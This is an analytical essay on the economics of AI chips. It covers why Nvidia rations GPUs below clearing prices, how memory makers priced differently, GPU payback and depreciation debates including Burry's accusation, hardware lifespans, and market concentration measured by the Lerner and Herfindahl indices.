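Huang's stated reason is that he wants Nvidia to be dependable. *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (Gilbert and Klemperer, 2000) explains how charging less than the market will bear can be profitable. In the paper's model, customers must make an irrecoverable investment before they can buy. Fewer invest if they expect the seller to take all the gains in a shortage, so a seller can sometimes earn more by keeping its price low and accepting that it will run out.

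AI data centers fit this description well. Huang said on the August call that a one-gigawatt site now costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia can earn about $40 billion. The other $20 billion pays for things such as land, buildings, power and cooling, which customers often have to arrange two or three years ahead. Nvidia takes risks too, because it has committed $390 billion to suppliers and other capacity. Of that, $203 billion falls due in the next fiscal year, so in a slump Nvidia would badly need customers to keep buying.

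thezvi objects that customers cannot depend on a seller that cannot deliver. But a company planning a building may prefer a known price and an uncertain wait to quick delivery at an unknown price. If this explanation is right, Nvidia should charge steady prices for existing products and announce increases well in advance.

Fairness could also hold prices down. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports a telephone survey of people in Toronto and Vancouver. In it, 71% of respondents thought it unfair for a car dealer with a two-month waiting list to start charging $200 above list price, but 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to raise the price of lettuce by 30 cents when his wholesale cost rose by that amount. If Nvidia worries about the same reaction, it would pass on higher costs dollar for dollar but not raise prices just because demand is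 strong. Corporate buyers may care less about fairness than shoppers do, but they still remember which suppliers overcharged them.

Software may also give Nvidia a reason to care who gets its chips. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huang says its main value comes from the several hundred million GPUs that can run those programs. A low price normally helps a company build such a base, but not in a shortage, when Nvidia sells every chip either way. However, startups mostly rely on CUDA, while hyperscalers and the largest labs can write their own low-level software. Nvidia would therefore want to spread its chips widely, which an auction might not do.

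Moderate prices also make it less attractive for customers to design their own chips. Patel suggested to Huang that, because Nvidia's margins are around 70%, a customer's own chip can be much worse and still be worth making. Huang replied that companies that help design custom chips, such as Broadcom, have margins of about 65%, so customers save little. Even with Huang's figure, Nvidia has a strong reason to hold prices down. A custom chip that costs $7,500 to make would sell for about $21,400 at a 65% margin. To be worth buying, it would need to do 71% as much work as Nvidia's chip if Nvidia charges $30,000, but only 48% as much if Nvidia charges $45,000.

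The weakness of this explanation is that a new chip takes years to design. A customer deciding today whether to design one cares about Nvidia's price when the chip is ready, and Nvidia could cut its price then. Milgrom and Roberts showed in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (1982) that a low price can still discourage rivals if it persuades them that the seller's costs are low. That is unlikely here because Nvidia publishes its gross margin every quarter. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all developed their own chips, though they might have done more if Nvidia had charged more.

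Rationing also gives Nvidia power over its customers. If each GPU is worth $15,000 more than its price, a place in the queue for 100,000 of them is worth $1.5 billion, and a customer with that much at stake might hesitate to annoy Nvidia. If this is why Nvidia rations, we would expect it to treat customers who build rival chips worse, but there is little public sign of that. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already have Rubin racks running, and Amazon has agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. But a threat can work without Nvidia carrying it out, so this evidence does not rule out the explanation.

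Fear of antitrust action seems the least convincing reason. A sudden price jump could attract more attention from regulators already looking at Nvidia, and in Europe an excessive price can itself be illegal. But in the United States, a company that gained its monopoly lawfully may charge monopoly prices, as the Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Favoring loyal customers is legally riskier than charging high prices. A company mainly afraid of regulators would probably publish its allocation rules or hold an open auction, and Nvidia does neither.

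### The August price rise

The price rises of over 15% on servers shipping in early 2027 test these explanations. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that server builders had notified customers such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle of the increases. Four days later, Nvidia confirmed that price increases would take effect in the quarter starting in late January. Kress blamed memory prices, which had risen more than Nvidia expected. She forecast that Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January, then recover to between 72% and 73%.

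The fairness explanation predicts that a company will pass on its costs, but the margin forecast suggests that Nvidia is doing more than that. The table shows the example chip with a 15% price increase and an assumed $2,000 rise in production cost.

| | Before | Cost passed on exactly | 15% increase | Clearing price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's price | $30,000 | $32,000 | $34,500 | $45,000 |
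| Production cost | $7,500 | $9,500 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $22,500 | $22,500 | $25,000 | $35,500 |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 75% | 70% | 72% | 79% |
| First buyer's gain | $15,000 | $13,000 | $10,500 | $0 |

If Nvidia raised the price only enough to cover the added cost, its margin would fall to about 70%, below its forecast. A 15% price increase also lowers the margin, but only to just over 72%, which is within the forecast range, and it raises Nvidia's gross profit by $2,500 per chip.

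The 15% figure is for whole servers, including parts that Nvidia does not make, so Nvidia's own prices may have risen less. Nvidia's overall margin also depends on which products it sells. But if the margin on a chip falls from 75% to 72.5%, gross profit per chip still rises as long as the price goes up by more than about 3.5%. Nvidia probably took some of the scarcity rent as well as covering its costs.

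The 15% price increase still left most of the rent to Nvidia's customers. In the example, the first buyer keeps $10,500 of the original $15,000. The increase was also modest compared with the rise in B300 rental rates, which Kress said in November had gone up more than 60% since its introduction. Customers had about five months' notice. The modest increase and the notice both fit the idea that Nvidia is protecting customers' willingness to invest.

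Huang's promise to honor quoted prices is harder to check. According to the reports, the increase depends on shipping date, so it may apply to orders that customers had already placed. If Nvidia changed a price it had quoted on those orders, it broke his promise. Dagens PS's *Nvidia varnar* (2026) also mentions industry reports of an earlier increase in July, and two increases within months would make Nvidia look less dependable.

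Nvidia showed much less restraint with the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card whose price it nearly doubled between launch and August. People buy these cards from shops, often one or two at a time, without first spending billions on a data centre. A general sense of fairness would have restrained this price too, so it seems more likely that Nvidia holds back where its customers are large and plan years ahead.

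### Why memory makers did raise their prices

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron faced a similar shortage and let their prices soar. Mint's *NVIDIA’s $96 billion AI surge faces a margin squeeze* (2026) describes them as the only semiconductor companies whose sales growth rivals Nvidia's. 聯合新聞網 reports that TrendForce, a market research firm, expects the largest cloud companies' capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027, and the share spent on memory and flash storage to rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. Spending on everything else would then fall by about 9%, which looks too extreme given Nvidia's own growth forecast, unless TrendForce counts much of the memory inside GPU systems as memory spending. Either way, much of the extra money is going to the memory makers.

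Memory makers also deal repeatedly with the same large customers, so repeat dealing alone does not keep prices down. Fear of antitrust action does not either, since Samsung has reason to fear it after pleading guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices and paying a $300 million fine.

Unlike Nvidia's GPUs, though, ordinary DRAM is standardized. A server builder can often replace one maker's chips with another's, and buyers do not write software for a particular brand. They are also used to prices that rise and fall with the market. A company that pays five times as much for memory this year will be angry, but it will not have built its systems around Samsung's chips. Memory makers also face less risk of competition from their customers, because cloud companies design their own accelerators but do not make their own DRAM.

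TSMC's customers design chips for a specific TSMC process and cannot easily move them. Huang says that he and TSMC have no legal contract and rely on "rough justice", in which each side sometimes gets the better deal. TSMC has very high margins, but nothing suggests that it auctions its wafers. Of the five companies, the two whose customers build around their products ration supply, and the three that sell largely interchangeable products let prices rise. The sample is small, but the pattern supports the explanations based on customers' investments and on rival chips better than those based on fairness or antitrust.

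### Who gains from the queue

A low price with a queue favors companies that order early. Amazon's agreement for 2 million GPUs runs through July 2028, and few smaller companies can commit that far ahead. Ordering early is also risky, because rents could fall before the chips arrive.

Companies with finished sites also gain, because Nvidia may serve them before customers whose buildings are late. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) reports that Kress told analysts in November that land, power and a building shell were "a great asset for anyone to hold". She said Nvidia would focus its future help for partners on these. That help could let more companies reach the front of the queue, but Nvidia would choose which ones.

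Cheap capital is worth even more when Nvidia allocates GPUs by queue than it would be in an auction. The neocloud in the earlier example, which spends $50,000 per GPU and earns a return of about 15%, gains almost nothing if its investors require 15%. To a company that can borrow at 7%, the same income is worth about $61,500 today, a gain of $11,500 per GPU. In an auction, companies with cheap capital would bid the price up and lose part of this advantage. Nvidia also gives some investment-grade customers longer to pay for large orders, which adds to their advantage.

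Companies that rent GPUs get little or none of the discount. An owner charges what the rental market allows, whether the GPU cost $30,000 or $45,000. Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, Observer reports. Nvidia had already sold those chips, so the extra money went to their owners. Renters benefit only indirectly, if higher profits lead owners to build more capacity.

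Nvidia can recover part of this rent without raising its prices. Under an arrangement that Kress described in August, Nvidia guarantees a neocloud a minimum revenue by promising to pay for part of its capacity, and receives a share of any revenue above that minimum. "We get paid twice," she said. Kress gave no percentage, but suppose the rental rate is $2 an hour above the minimum and Nvidia takes 20% of the excess. It would earn about $3,500 a year on each GPU rented around the clock. Over five years, that would be about $17,500, more than the $15,000 it gave up by selling the example chip below the clearing price.

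If rents fell, Nvidia's share would shrink and it might have to pay for capacity that nobody wanted. The arrangement therefore works like a price that follows the rental market, while the chip's quoted price stays the same. Kress expects it to bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term, which is small compared with data-center sales of over $100 billion a quarter.

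## How long does a GPU take to pay for itself, and how long does it keep its value?

An owner who rents out a GPU recovers its cost gradually. The payback period is how long the rental income, after running costs, takes to equal what the owner paid:

T = C / (8,760 × u × p − k)

C is the cost of the GPU plus its share of the server, network and storage. u is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that customers pay for, p is the hourly rent, and k is the yearly running cost.

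Reasonable inputs for an H100 are a purchase price of $40,000, 90% utilization and running costs of $5,000 a year. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, uses the same price and estimates $0.05 an hour for electricity and $0.36 for data center space, or about $3,600 a year. Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, allow 3% of the purchase price a year for maintenance, which would add $1,200. The table applies these inputs to SemiAnalysis' one-year rents at their low point and five months later.

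| | $1.70 an hour (October 2025) | $2.35 an hour (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Rental income per year | $13,400 | $18,500 |
| Left after running costs | $8,400 | $13,500 |
| Payback, no interest | 4.8 years | 3.0 years |
| Payback, $3,600 a year in interest | 8.3 years | 4.0 years |
| Payback, no interest, rent falling 18% a year | Never | 5.1 years |

Rent rose 38% between the two dates, but the money left after running costs rose 61%, because those costs stayed the same. For the same reason, idle time cuts that remainder by a larger percentage than it cuts rent. If customers paid for only 60% of the hours at $1.70 an hour, the owner would keep $3,900 a year and need ten years to recover the cost.

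The $3,600 is 9% interest on the full $40,000 every year, which is too high for most owners because they pay their loans down. If the owner pays interest only on the remaining debt and puts all remaining income toward the loan, payback takes 6.5 years at the lower rent and 3.6 years at the higher one.

The formula also assumes that the owner can renew at the same rent every year. A100s have the longest price record here. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and Zeoli finds that they now rent for $1.02 to $1.58, a decline of about 18% a year. If an H100's rent fell that fast from $1.70 an hour, the owner would recover about $22,000 of the $40,000 before rent stopped covering running costs in the sixth year. The 18% figure is probably too high, because it starts from an Amazon list price, and Amazon's list prices are higher than most.

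Zeoli also estimates the earnings of an H100 bought in the second half of 2023. At spot rents and 70% utilization, it made $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, paying for itself in about 17 months. But few owners could have rented out a whole cluster at those rents. On successive one-year contracts at SemiAnalysis' prices, the same GPU would have taken about three and a half years to pay for itself. Contract customers usually pay whether or not they use the machine, so 90% utilization is a fairer assumption, which shortens the payback period to 2.7 years.

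### The break-even rent

Companies do not charge the whole cost of a GPU against profit in the year they buy it. They depreciate it, which means spreading the cost over its useful life, the number of years they expect to use it. Most large buyers charge the same amount every year, a method called straight-line depreciation. The break-even rent just covers this charge and the running costs:

p* = (C / n + k) / (8,760 × u)

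n is the useful life in years. The table uses the same H100 and leaves out interest, which at $3,600 a year would add $0.46 to each break-even rent.

| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Break-even rent | Yearly profit at $1.70 | Yearly profit at $2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,333 | $2.33 | −$4,900 | $200 |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $1.90 | −$1,600 | $3,500 |
| 5 years | $8,000 | $1.65 | $400 | $5,500 |
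| 6 years | $6,667 | $1.48 | $1,700 | $6,900 |

At $1.70 an hour, an owner who assumes a GPU will last six years reports a profit, while one who assumes four years reports a loss on the same chip and the same cash income. The assumed life only changes when the cost appears in the accounts. An owner who assumes six years but has to scrap the chip after three must record the remaining $20,000 as a loss all at once.

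Published estimates of what a GPU costs per hour depend on how long it is assumed to last. Zhuang and colleagues assume three years for the A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, and get $0.78 an hour, including $0.64 of depreciation. With a six-year life, the total would be $0.46.

### What the companies assume

Large cloud companies do not report GPUs separately, but choose a useful life for servers and network equipment as a group. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects most of the figures in the table from annual reports. Oracle's figures come from *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), and Nebius' come from *Nebius Group Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (MarketBeat, 2026).

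| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | From 4 to 6 years in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | From 4 to 6 years in 2023 |
| Amazon | 6 years, some equipment 5 | From 5 to 6 years in January 2024; some back to 5 in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years | From 5 to 6 years in 2024 |
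| CoreWeave | 6 years | From 5 to 6 years in January 2023 |
| Nebius | 5 years | From 4 to 5 years in early 2026 |

Microsoft gives such a wide range of useful lives that investors cannot tell which one it uses for GPUs. It attributed its 2022 extension of server life to software that made its equipment run more efficiently and to advances in technology, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. In July 2026 it also extended the life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, CFO Dive reports, but this does not affect servers.

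On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its equipment would last, citing faster development of technology, particularly AI. Meta lengthened its estimate the same day. Amazon's change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation and cut its net income by $1.0 billion. Amazon had expected to lose $700 million of operating profit. The effect was larger, probably because the shorter life also applied to equipment it bought during the year. Meta's change cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Without the change, Meta's depreciation for the year would have been about 16% higher.

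Nebius cited market conditions and customers' commitments to use its capacity when it moved to a five-year depreciation period. Its capacity had been sold out for three quarters in a row. CoreWeave moved to six years much earlier, when it was so small that the change lowered its 2023 expenses by only $20 million.

The sums are now far larger. Alphabet had $203.7 billion of technical infrastructure in service at the end of 2025, and about 60% of it ($122 billion) was servers and network equipment, according to the accounts reproduced by edgar.tools (2026). Straight-line depreciation on that equipment would be about $20 billion a year over six years, or $41 billion a year over three. The actual difference is smaller because Alphabet has already fully depreciated some of its older servers.

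### Burry's accusation

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 collapse of the American housing market, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by extending the useful lives of their hardware, which he called a common fraud. He argued that Nvidia's products have cycles of two to three years, so customers should not depreciate them over five or six. *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Burry's estimate that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By 2028, Burry expected Oracle to overstate its profits by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%.

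Burry later published estimates based on a useful life of 2.5 years. According to Finviz's *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting*, he put the average overstatement of profits at 24%, with Oracle's as high as 62%, and estimated that the companies' assets would be overvalued by $226 billion through 2028. Finviz also says that a 2.5-year useful life would wipe out reported profits, but that does not follow from an average overstatement of 24%.

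In September 2025, The Economist estimated that a three-year life would lower the five largest cloud companies' yearly pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8%. Burry's $176 billion works out to nearly $59 billion a year. Most of the difference is probably because he was projecting the cost of much larger fleets.

Nvidia answered in a memo to analysts that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that matches how long the chips last and how heavily customers use them. The memo also said that A100s from 2020 were still busy, according to The American Bazaar. Burry replied that he stood by his analysis. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had already told investors that A100s shipped "six years ago" were running at full utilization, as Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt* reports. Nvidia had actually started shipping them about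 five and a half years earlier, and it sells more chips if customers believe that the chips last.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, makes a better case against the fraud charge. Accounting rules define an asset's useful life as the period a particular company expects to use it, so two companies with different replacement plans can correctly assign different lives to the same server. He adds that companies that overestimate useful life eventually record losses. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early, though IntuitionLabs notes that Amazon did not say whether this equipment included GPUs.

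Cooper also notes that a company depreciates only the part of the cost it doesn't expect to recover by reselling the equipment. If the owner of the $40,000 H100 plans to sell it after 2.5 years for $23,333, the yearly charge is $6,667, the same as over six years with no resale value. So Burry's short life implies a large overstatement only if used chips are worth much less than that. In early 2026, used H100 servers were selling for about 55% to 66% of their 2023 cost, while six-year straight-line depreciation would have valued them at 50% to 58%. On that evidence, a six-year schedule was about right for Hopper chips, though a shortage was supporting resale prices.

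The break-even calculation supports the same conclusion. An H100 must rent for $2.66 an hour to break even over 2.5 years with no resale value. SemiAnalysis' one-year rental price was below that from the spring of 2024 to at least April 2026, so an owner renting at those prices would have been losing money the whole time if Burry were right about the chip's useful life and used chips were worthless.

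### When the cost appears in the accounts

Straight-line depreciation can give a misleading picture of a fast-growing company even when the useful life is correct. Zeoli thinks hyperscalers' margins look too good because GPUs earn most of their money early, while straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year. In his example, an H100 bought in 2023 earns about $101,000 over six years, half of it in the first two, assuming $2.35 an hour in the last three. He prefers sum-of-years-digits depreciation, which charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21. The charge would be about $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the last, instead of $6,667 every year.

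Growth makes the difference larger. If a fleet grows 50% a year, 61% of its chips are no more than two years old, and Zeoli calculates that straight-line depreciation equals 31% of the cash the chips earn after running costs. In a fleet that has stopped growing, it equals 40%. A company could therefore lose nine percentage points of margin just because it stopped expanding.

But Zeoli's result depends heavily on 2023 spot rents. At the one-year contract prices, with his other assumptions unchanged, the same H100 earns $15,800 in its first year, $9,800 in the second, $8,000 in the third and about $12,000 in each of the last three. The first two years bring in only 37% of the total, compared with 33% if earnings were spread evenly. Rents for B200s bought in 2025 rose after purchase, the opposite of the pattern he describes. Earnings are not front-loaded in 2026, though they probably will be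 again when supply catches up.

Cooper's main concern is that American accounting rules, unlike international ones, do not require companies to depreciate the parts of a large asset separately. Suppose that $25,000 of the $40,000 pays for a GPU that lasts four years and the other $15,000 pays for equipment that lasts eight. With separate schedules, depreciation would be $8,125 a year for the first four years. With a single schedule based on the cost-weighted average life of 5.5 years, it would be $7,273, so early profits would look higher.

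He also criticizes how companies apply a new estimate of useful life. They leave past years alone and spread the remaining value over the new remaining life. For example, a $40,000 chip two years into a five-year life has $24,000 left to depreciate. If its owner switches to a six-year life, the yearly charge drops from $8,000 to $6,000, which is less than it would have been if the owner had assumed six years from the start.

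Companies normally start depreciating equipment when it goes into service, so chips not yet in service get older without being depreciated. Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier, though much of that may be buildings. Jim Morrow, an investment manager who supports Burry's view and owns no technology stocks, told Fortune that $35 billion of GPUs waiting for electricity lose $1 billion in value a month. That figure assumes a three-year life. With a six-year life, the loss would be just under half a billion a month.

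### How long the hardware lasts

GPUs rarely wear out before newer ones make them obsolete. Zeoli traces the common claim that they last one to three years under heavy use to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. Another popular figure, a 9% yearly failure rate, comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted the job 220 times in 54 days. The 9% rate counts each interruption as a failed GPU, but engineers can fix most memory errors by restarting the chip and avoiding the bad part of its memory.

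Replacement records are more relevant. At NCSA, an American supercomputing center, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. These rates are based on only six replacements in total, and the H100 rate on about two replaced cards over 146 days, so the true H100 rate could be as high as 3% a year. Even at that rate, about five out of six cards would last six years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 older V100s at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a serious memory error.

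Cloud companies have kept some GPU models for a long time. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch by Zeoli's count, and Azure retired its V100s after eight. Google also runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own accelerators, at full utilization, according to an Alpine Macro research note covered by Fortune (2025). But these ages count from a model's launch, so a V100 that Azure bought three years later would have worked for only five years. Nvidia also eventually stops supporting old chips, and the version of its CUDA software released in August 2025 dropped the V100's generation.

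Cao and colleagues give a shorter estimate, saying that data centers typically retire GPUs after about three years, when warranties end, though many still work. To test this, they built a cluster of 128 used V100s and ran language models on it for a year. The cluster cost $32,000 to build in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. But the older chips use much more electricity per token, so they save money only where power is cheap. Three years is therefore closer to how long a first owner keeps a chip than to how long it stays usable.

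A GPU's memory may affect how long it stays useful more than its speed does. Cao and colleagues found 16 GB V100s selling in bulk for about $60 in March 2026, down from $10,000 at launch. That same month, forum users reported prices of $600 to $1,200 for the 32 GB version, which has the same processor. Hobbyists' preference for the card format explains some of the difference, but probably not a factor of ten. The H200's large rental premium over the H100 also suggests that memory matters more.

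### Old chips and new ones

Richard Jarc, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, estimated in 2025 that a GPU's economic life was only one to two years. He argued that AI companies were propping up demand for H100s by selling computing power to users below cost, and that Nvidia's move to yearly releases would make chips obsolete sooner. Since then, H100 rents have risen, CoreWeave has renewed A100 contracts into 2029, and some Hopper customers have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. According to Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*, CoreWeave's managers said H100s stayed popular partly because their software is mature and engineers know them well. Jarc's estimate was clearly too short for these chips, though investors still fund part of the demand.

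Alpine Macro gives three reasons why older chips hold their value: better software has made A100s two to three times as fast as they were at launch, inference does not always need the newest hardware, and Chinese buyers want any chips they can get. The software argument is the weakest, because an A100's rent depends on how much it can do compared with newer chips, which benefit from better software too.

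Competition can quickly make old machines unprofitable, as it did in Bitcoin mining. DSHR's Blog cites an estimate that mining machines stayed profitable for only 16 months because manufacturers kept releasing more power-efficient ones, although miners assumed five years in their accounts. Electricity is a much smaller share of a GPU's costs than of a mining machine's. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, mostly for space, and brings in around three times that, so an owner with spare space has no reason to switch it off.

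Most owners, however, do not have spare capacity. When a building has a fixed supply of power, every old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' composite prices were about $2.80 for the H100 and $3.68 for the B200, or $4.00 and $3.68 an hour per kilowatt, so an owner would have gained nothing by replacing H100s. By late November, the implied prices were $2.95 and $9.52, or $4.21 and $9.52 an hour per kilowatt.

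At the November prices, swapping 1,000 H100s for 700 B200s would use the same power and raise rental income from $23 million to $53 million a year. If each B200 cost $57,500 installed, the owner would pay about $40 million and recover it from the extra rent in under a year and a half, even without selling the H100s. This assumes the owner can get B200s and rents stay high until then. A customer's contract may also prevent the swap. Still, an owner short of power could sensibly retire an H100 after four years even if it still makes good money, and somebody with spare power could use it for several more years.

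### Are GPUs beating their depreciation schedules?

In October, a16z found that GPU rents were 9% to 143% above the level implied by six-year straight-line depreciation. Asianet Newsable took this as a sign that GPUs were holding their value much better than expected. They were holding it better than Burry had expected, but the comparison cannot show that GPUs will last longer than six years.

One problem is that rent and value do not fall together. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour for exactly six years and then stops working, its value falls in a straight line, ignoring interest and running costs, because each year there is one year's less rent to collect. After four years, it has a third of its value left but still rents for $2 an hour. That is 200% above the $0.67 it would rent for if rent had fallen in line with value, even though six years was the correct estimate of its life.

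The starting date matters too. Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020, so a six-year line starting then would have reached zero in May 2026. Rent can't be 9% above zero, so a16z's line must start later. A later start raises the line in October 2026 unless the starting rent was lower.

The result also changes quickly with the market, even when the chips are no more durable than before. In the first half of 2023, SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 price was about $3.05. A straight-line decline from there to zero over six years gives $1.78 for October 2025, when the actual price was $1.70, 4% lower. By April 2026 the line had fallen to about $1.53, but the actual price had risen to $2.40, 57% above it.

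a16z also has a financial interest in the question. a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* explains that Ornn is developing "residual value protection", a product that uses market estimates of a GPU's future value in place of straight-line schedules. Ornn will find it easier to sell if customers think those schedules are wrong.

The udn article *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (August 2026) similarly suggests that because rents for older chips have risen rather than fallen, the hyperscalers could extend the chips' useful lives further and report higher profits. That would be a mistake if the rents come from a shortage. A customer who cannot get a B200 will pay well for an H100, but only until B200s are available. Higher rents do extend a chip's economic life, as SemiAnalysis argues, but only if they last.

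Very few GPUs have reached the six-year life that companies assume in their accounts. Zeoli counts about $670 billion of capital spending planned by the four largest buyers for 2026, compared with $230 billion in 2024. Most of their chips are therefore young, and the H100s bought in 2023 will not turn six until 2029. The A100s still working at six come from a much smaller generation and reached that age during a shortage.

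### What a glut would do

If supply caught up, competition could push the rent of a B200 down to its break-even level, which is $2.17 an hour assuming an installed cost of $57,500, a six-year life, 90% utilization and running costs of $7,500 a year. A B200 does 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 and about 7 times as much as an A100, so a customer who cared only about speed would then pay no more than $0.94 an hour for an H100 and $0.30 for an A100.

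At a rent of $0.94 an hour, an H100 would earn its owner about $2,400 a year after running costs, so someone who had just paid $40,000 for it would need more than 16 years to recover the money. An A100 rented at $0.30 an hour would not cover Zeoli's $0.40 running cost, so its owner would switch it off. Rents could fall further, since renting out a B200 for less than $2.17 an hour is still better than leaving it idle. Newer chips would also push rents down if they cost less for the same work.

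A glut would hurt recent buyers most. The owner of an H100 bought in 2023 has probably recovered all or nearly all of its cost. A B200 would take 2.7 years to pay for itself if rented at the April composite price, but only ten months at November's implied price. A company that orders servers now, after the latest price increases, and opens its cluster in late 2027 might not get either price.

A long contract shifts much of this risk to the customer. If a neocloud rents out the $40,000 H100 for five years at a price that covers depreciation over a six-year schedule, only the last $6,667 depends on what the GPU earns afterward. At a glut rent of $0.94 an hour, the sixth year would recover about $2,400 of that, leaving a loss of about $4,300 per GPU. The neocloud would lose far more if the customer stopped paying. Owners who rent by the hour or the year don't have this protection.

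The accounts would get worse too. Suppose a company had assumed its H100s would last six years, but decided when they were two years old that they would last only four in total. It would have to spread the remaining $26,667 per GPU over two years instead of four, doubling yearly depreciation to $13,333. At a rent of $0.94 an hour, it would lose about $10,900 a year on each GPU. It might also have to write down the chips immediately, because the rent expected over those two years, after running costs, would cover less than a fifth of their book value.

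## What do these prices say about market concentration?

GPU buyers in 2026 face both a dominant seller and a shortage, and either can push prices far above cost. A seller has market power when it can keep its price well above cost without losing many customers to rivals. In a shortage, prices rise even if hundreds of sellers compete, because none of them can make more.

Resale premiums are weak evidence of market power. If twenty small companies made identical GPUs at full capacity and took orders six months before delivery, a jump in demand during those months would let everyone who had already ordered resell at a profit, although no seller controlled the price. If new chips resell at a premium year after year, sellers are probably rationing them. But a company with market power could also charge the full market price itself and leave no premium.

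High rents are not much better evidence of concentration. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest owners of AI computing power increased their share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025, while the one-year rent for an H100 fell from about $2.80 an hour to about $1.70. If concentration among owners determined rents, rents should not have fallen so far. They rose only when capacity sold out in 2026, and even then the large listed neoclouds made operating losses.

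Nvidia's margin is better evidence, though a shortage can raise margins too.

### The Lerner index

The economist Abba Lerner proposed a simple measure of market power in 1934:

L = (P − MC) / P

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The index is zero when competition forces the price down to marginal cost, and approaches 1 as the price rises far above marginal cost. The table uses the production costs and prices given earlier and Nvidia's filed accounts for the quarter to July (Nvidia, 2026).

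| | Price or revenue | Cost | Lerner index |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, average Hopper price | $25,000 | $3,100 | 0.88 |
| B200 | $35,000 | $6,400 | 0.82 |
| Nvidia as a whole | $96.2 billion | $24.1 billion | 0.75 |
| Nvidia, including research and overheads | $96.2 billion | $32.5 billion | 0.66 |

The last row is there because people often defend high chip margins as necessary to pay for research, but research and overheads came to only 9% of Nvidia's revenue. The row is not a true Lerner index, because research costs don't rise with each extra chip.

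If a seller sets the most profitable price and can make enough units to meet demand, the index equals 1/ε, where ε is again the sensitivity of demand to price. An index of 0.75 would then imply an ε of about 1.3. But Nvidia is turning customers away, so neither condition holds, and it could probably charge more.

A more serious objection is that competitive sellers also earn high margins when they are at capacity. When the overall harvest is bad, a wheat farmer with a good crop sells it for far more than it cost to grow, though no farmer sets the price of wheat. Two facts suggest that capacity limits don't explain most of Nvidia's margin.

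Nvidia's H100 price stayed far above production cost even when the chips became easier to get. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, SemiAnalysis reported in September 2024 that Nvidia had cut the price to between $20,000 and $23,000. That was 25% to 35% below Epoch AI's average for 2023, but still more than six times the estimated production cost. Nvidia's overall gross margin barely changed, from 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024 to 73.4% a year later, when H100 rents were at their lowest (Nvidia 2025), and 74.8% in October 2026, after rents had risen sharply.

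Nvidia has also kept most of the income from the shortage. If chip designers were interchangeable, they would outbid each other for TSMC's wafers and for memory until their margins covered little more than research and overheads. Memory makers have taken a larger share this year, so Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71% or 72%, which is still very high.

Other chip designers also earn some of this margin. Huang estimates that custom chips carry margins of about 65%, and every designer that gets TSMC's wafers benefits from their moderate price. At equal production cost, a 75% margin means a price 40% higher than a 65% margin, which is a rough estimate of how much more Nvidia can charge than other successful designers.

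### From lithography to the labs

The Herfindahl index, or HHI, measures how concentrated a market is:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is each company's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The table gives ranges where the exact shares are unknown.

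| Layer | Main companies | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 10,000 |
| Manufacturing of frontier accelerators | TSMC | Over 8,100 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 3,300 |
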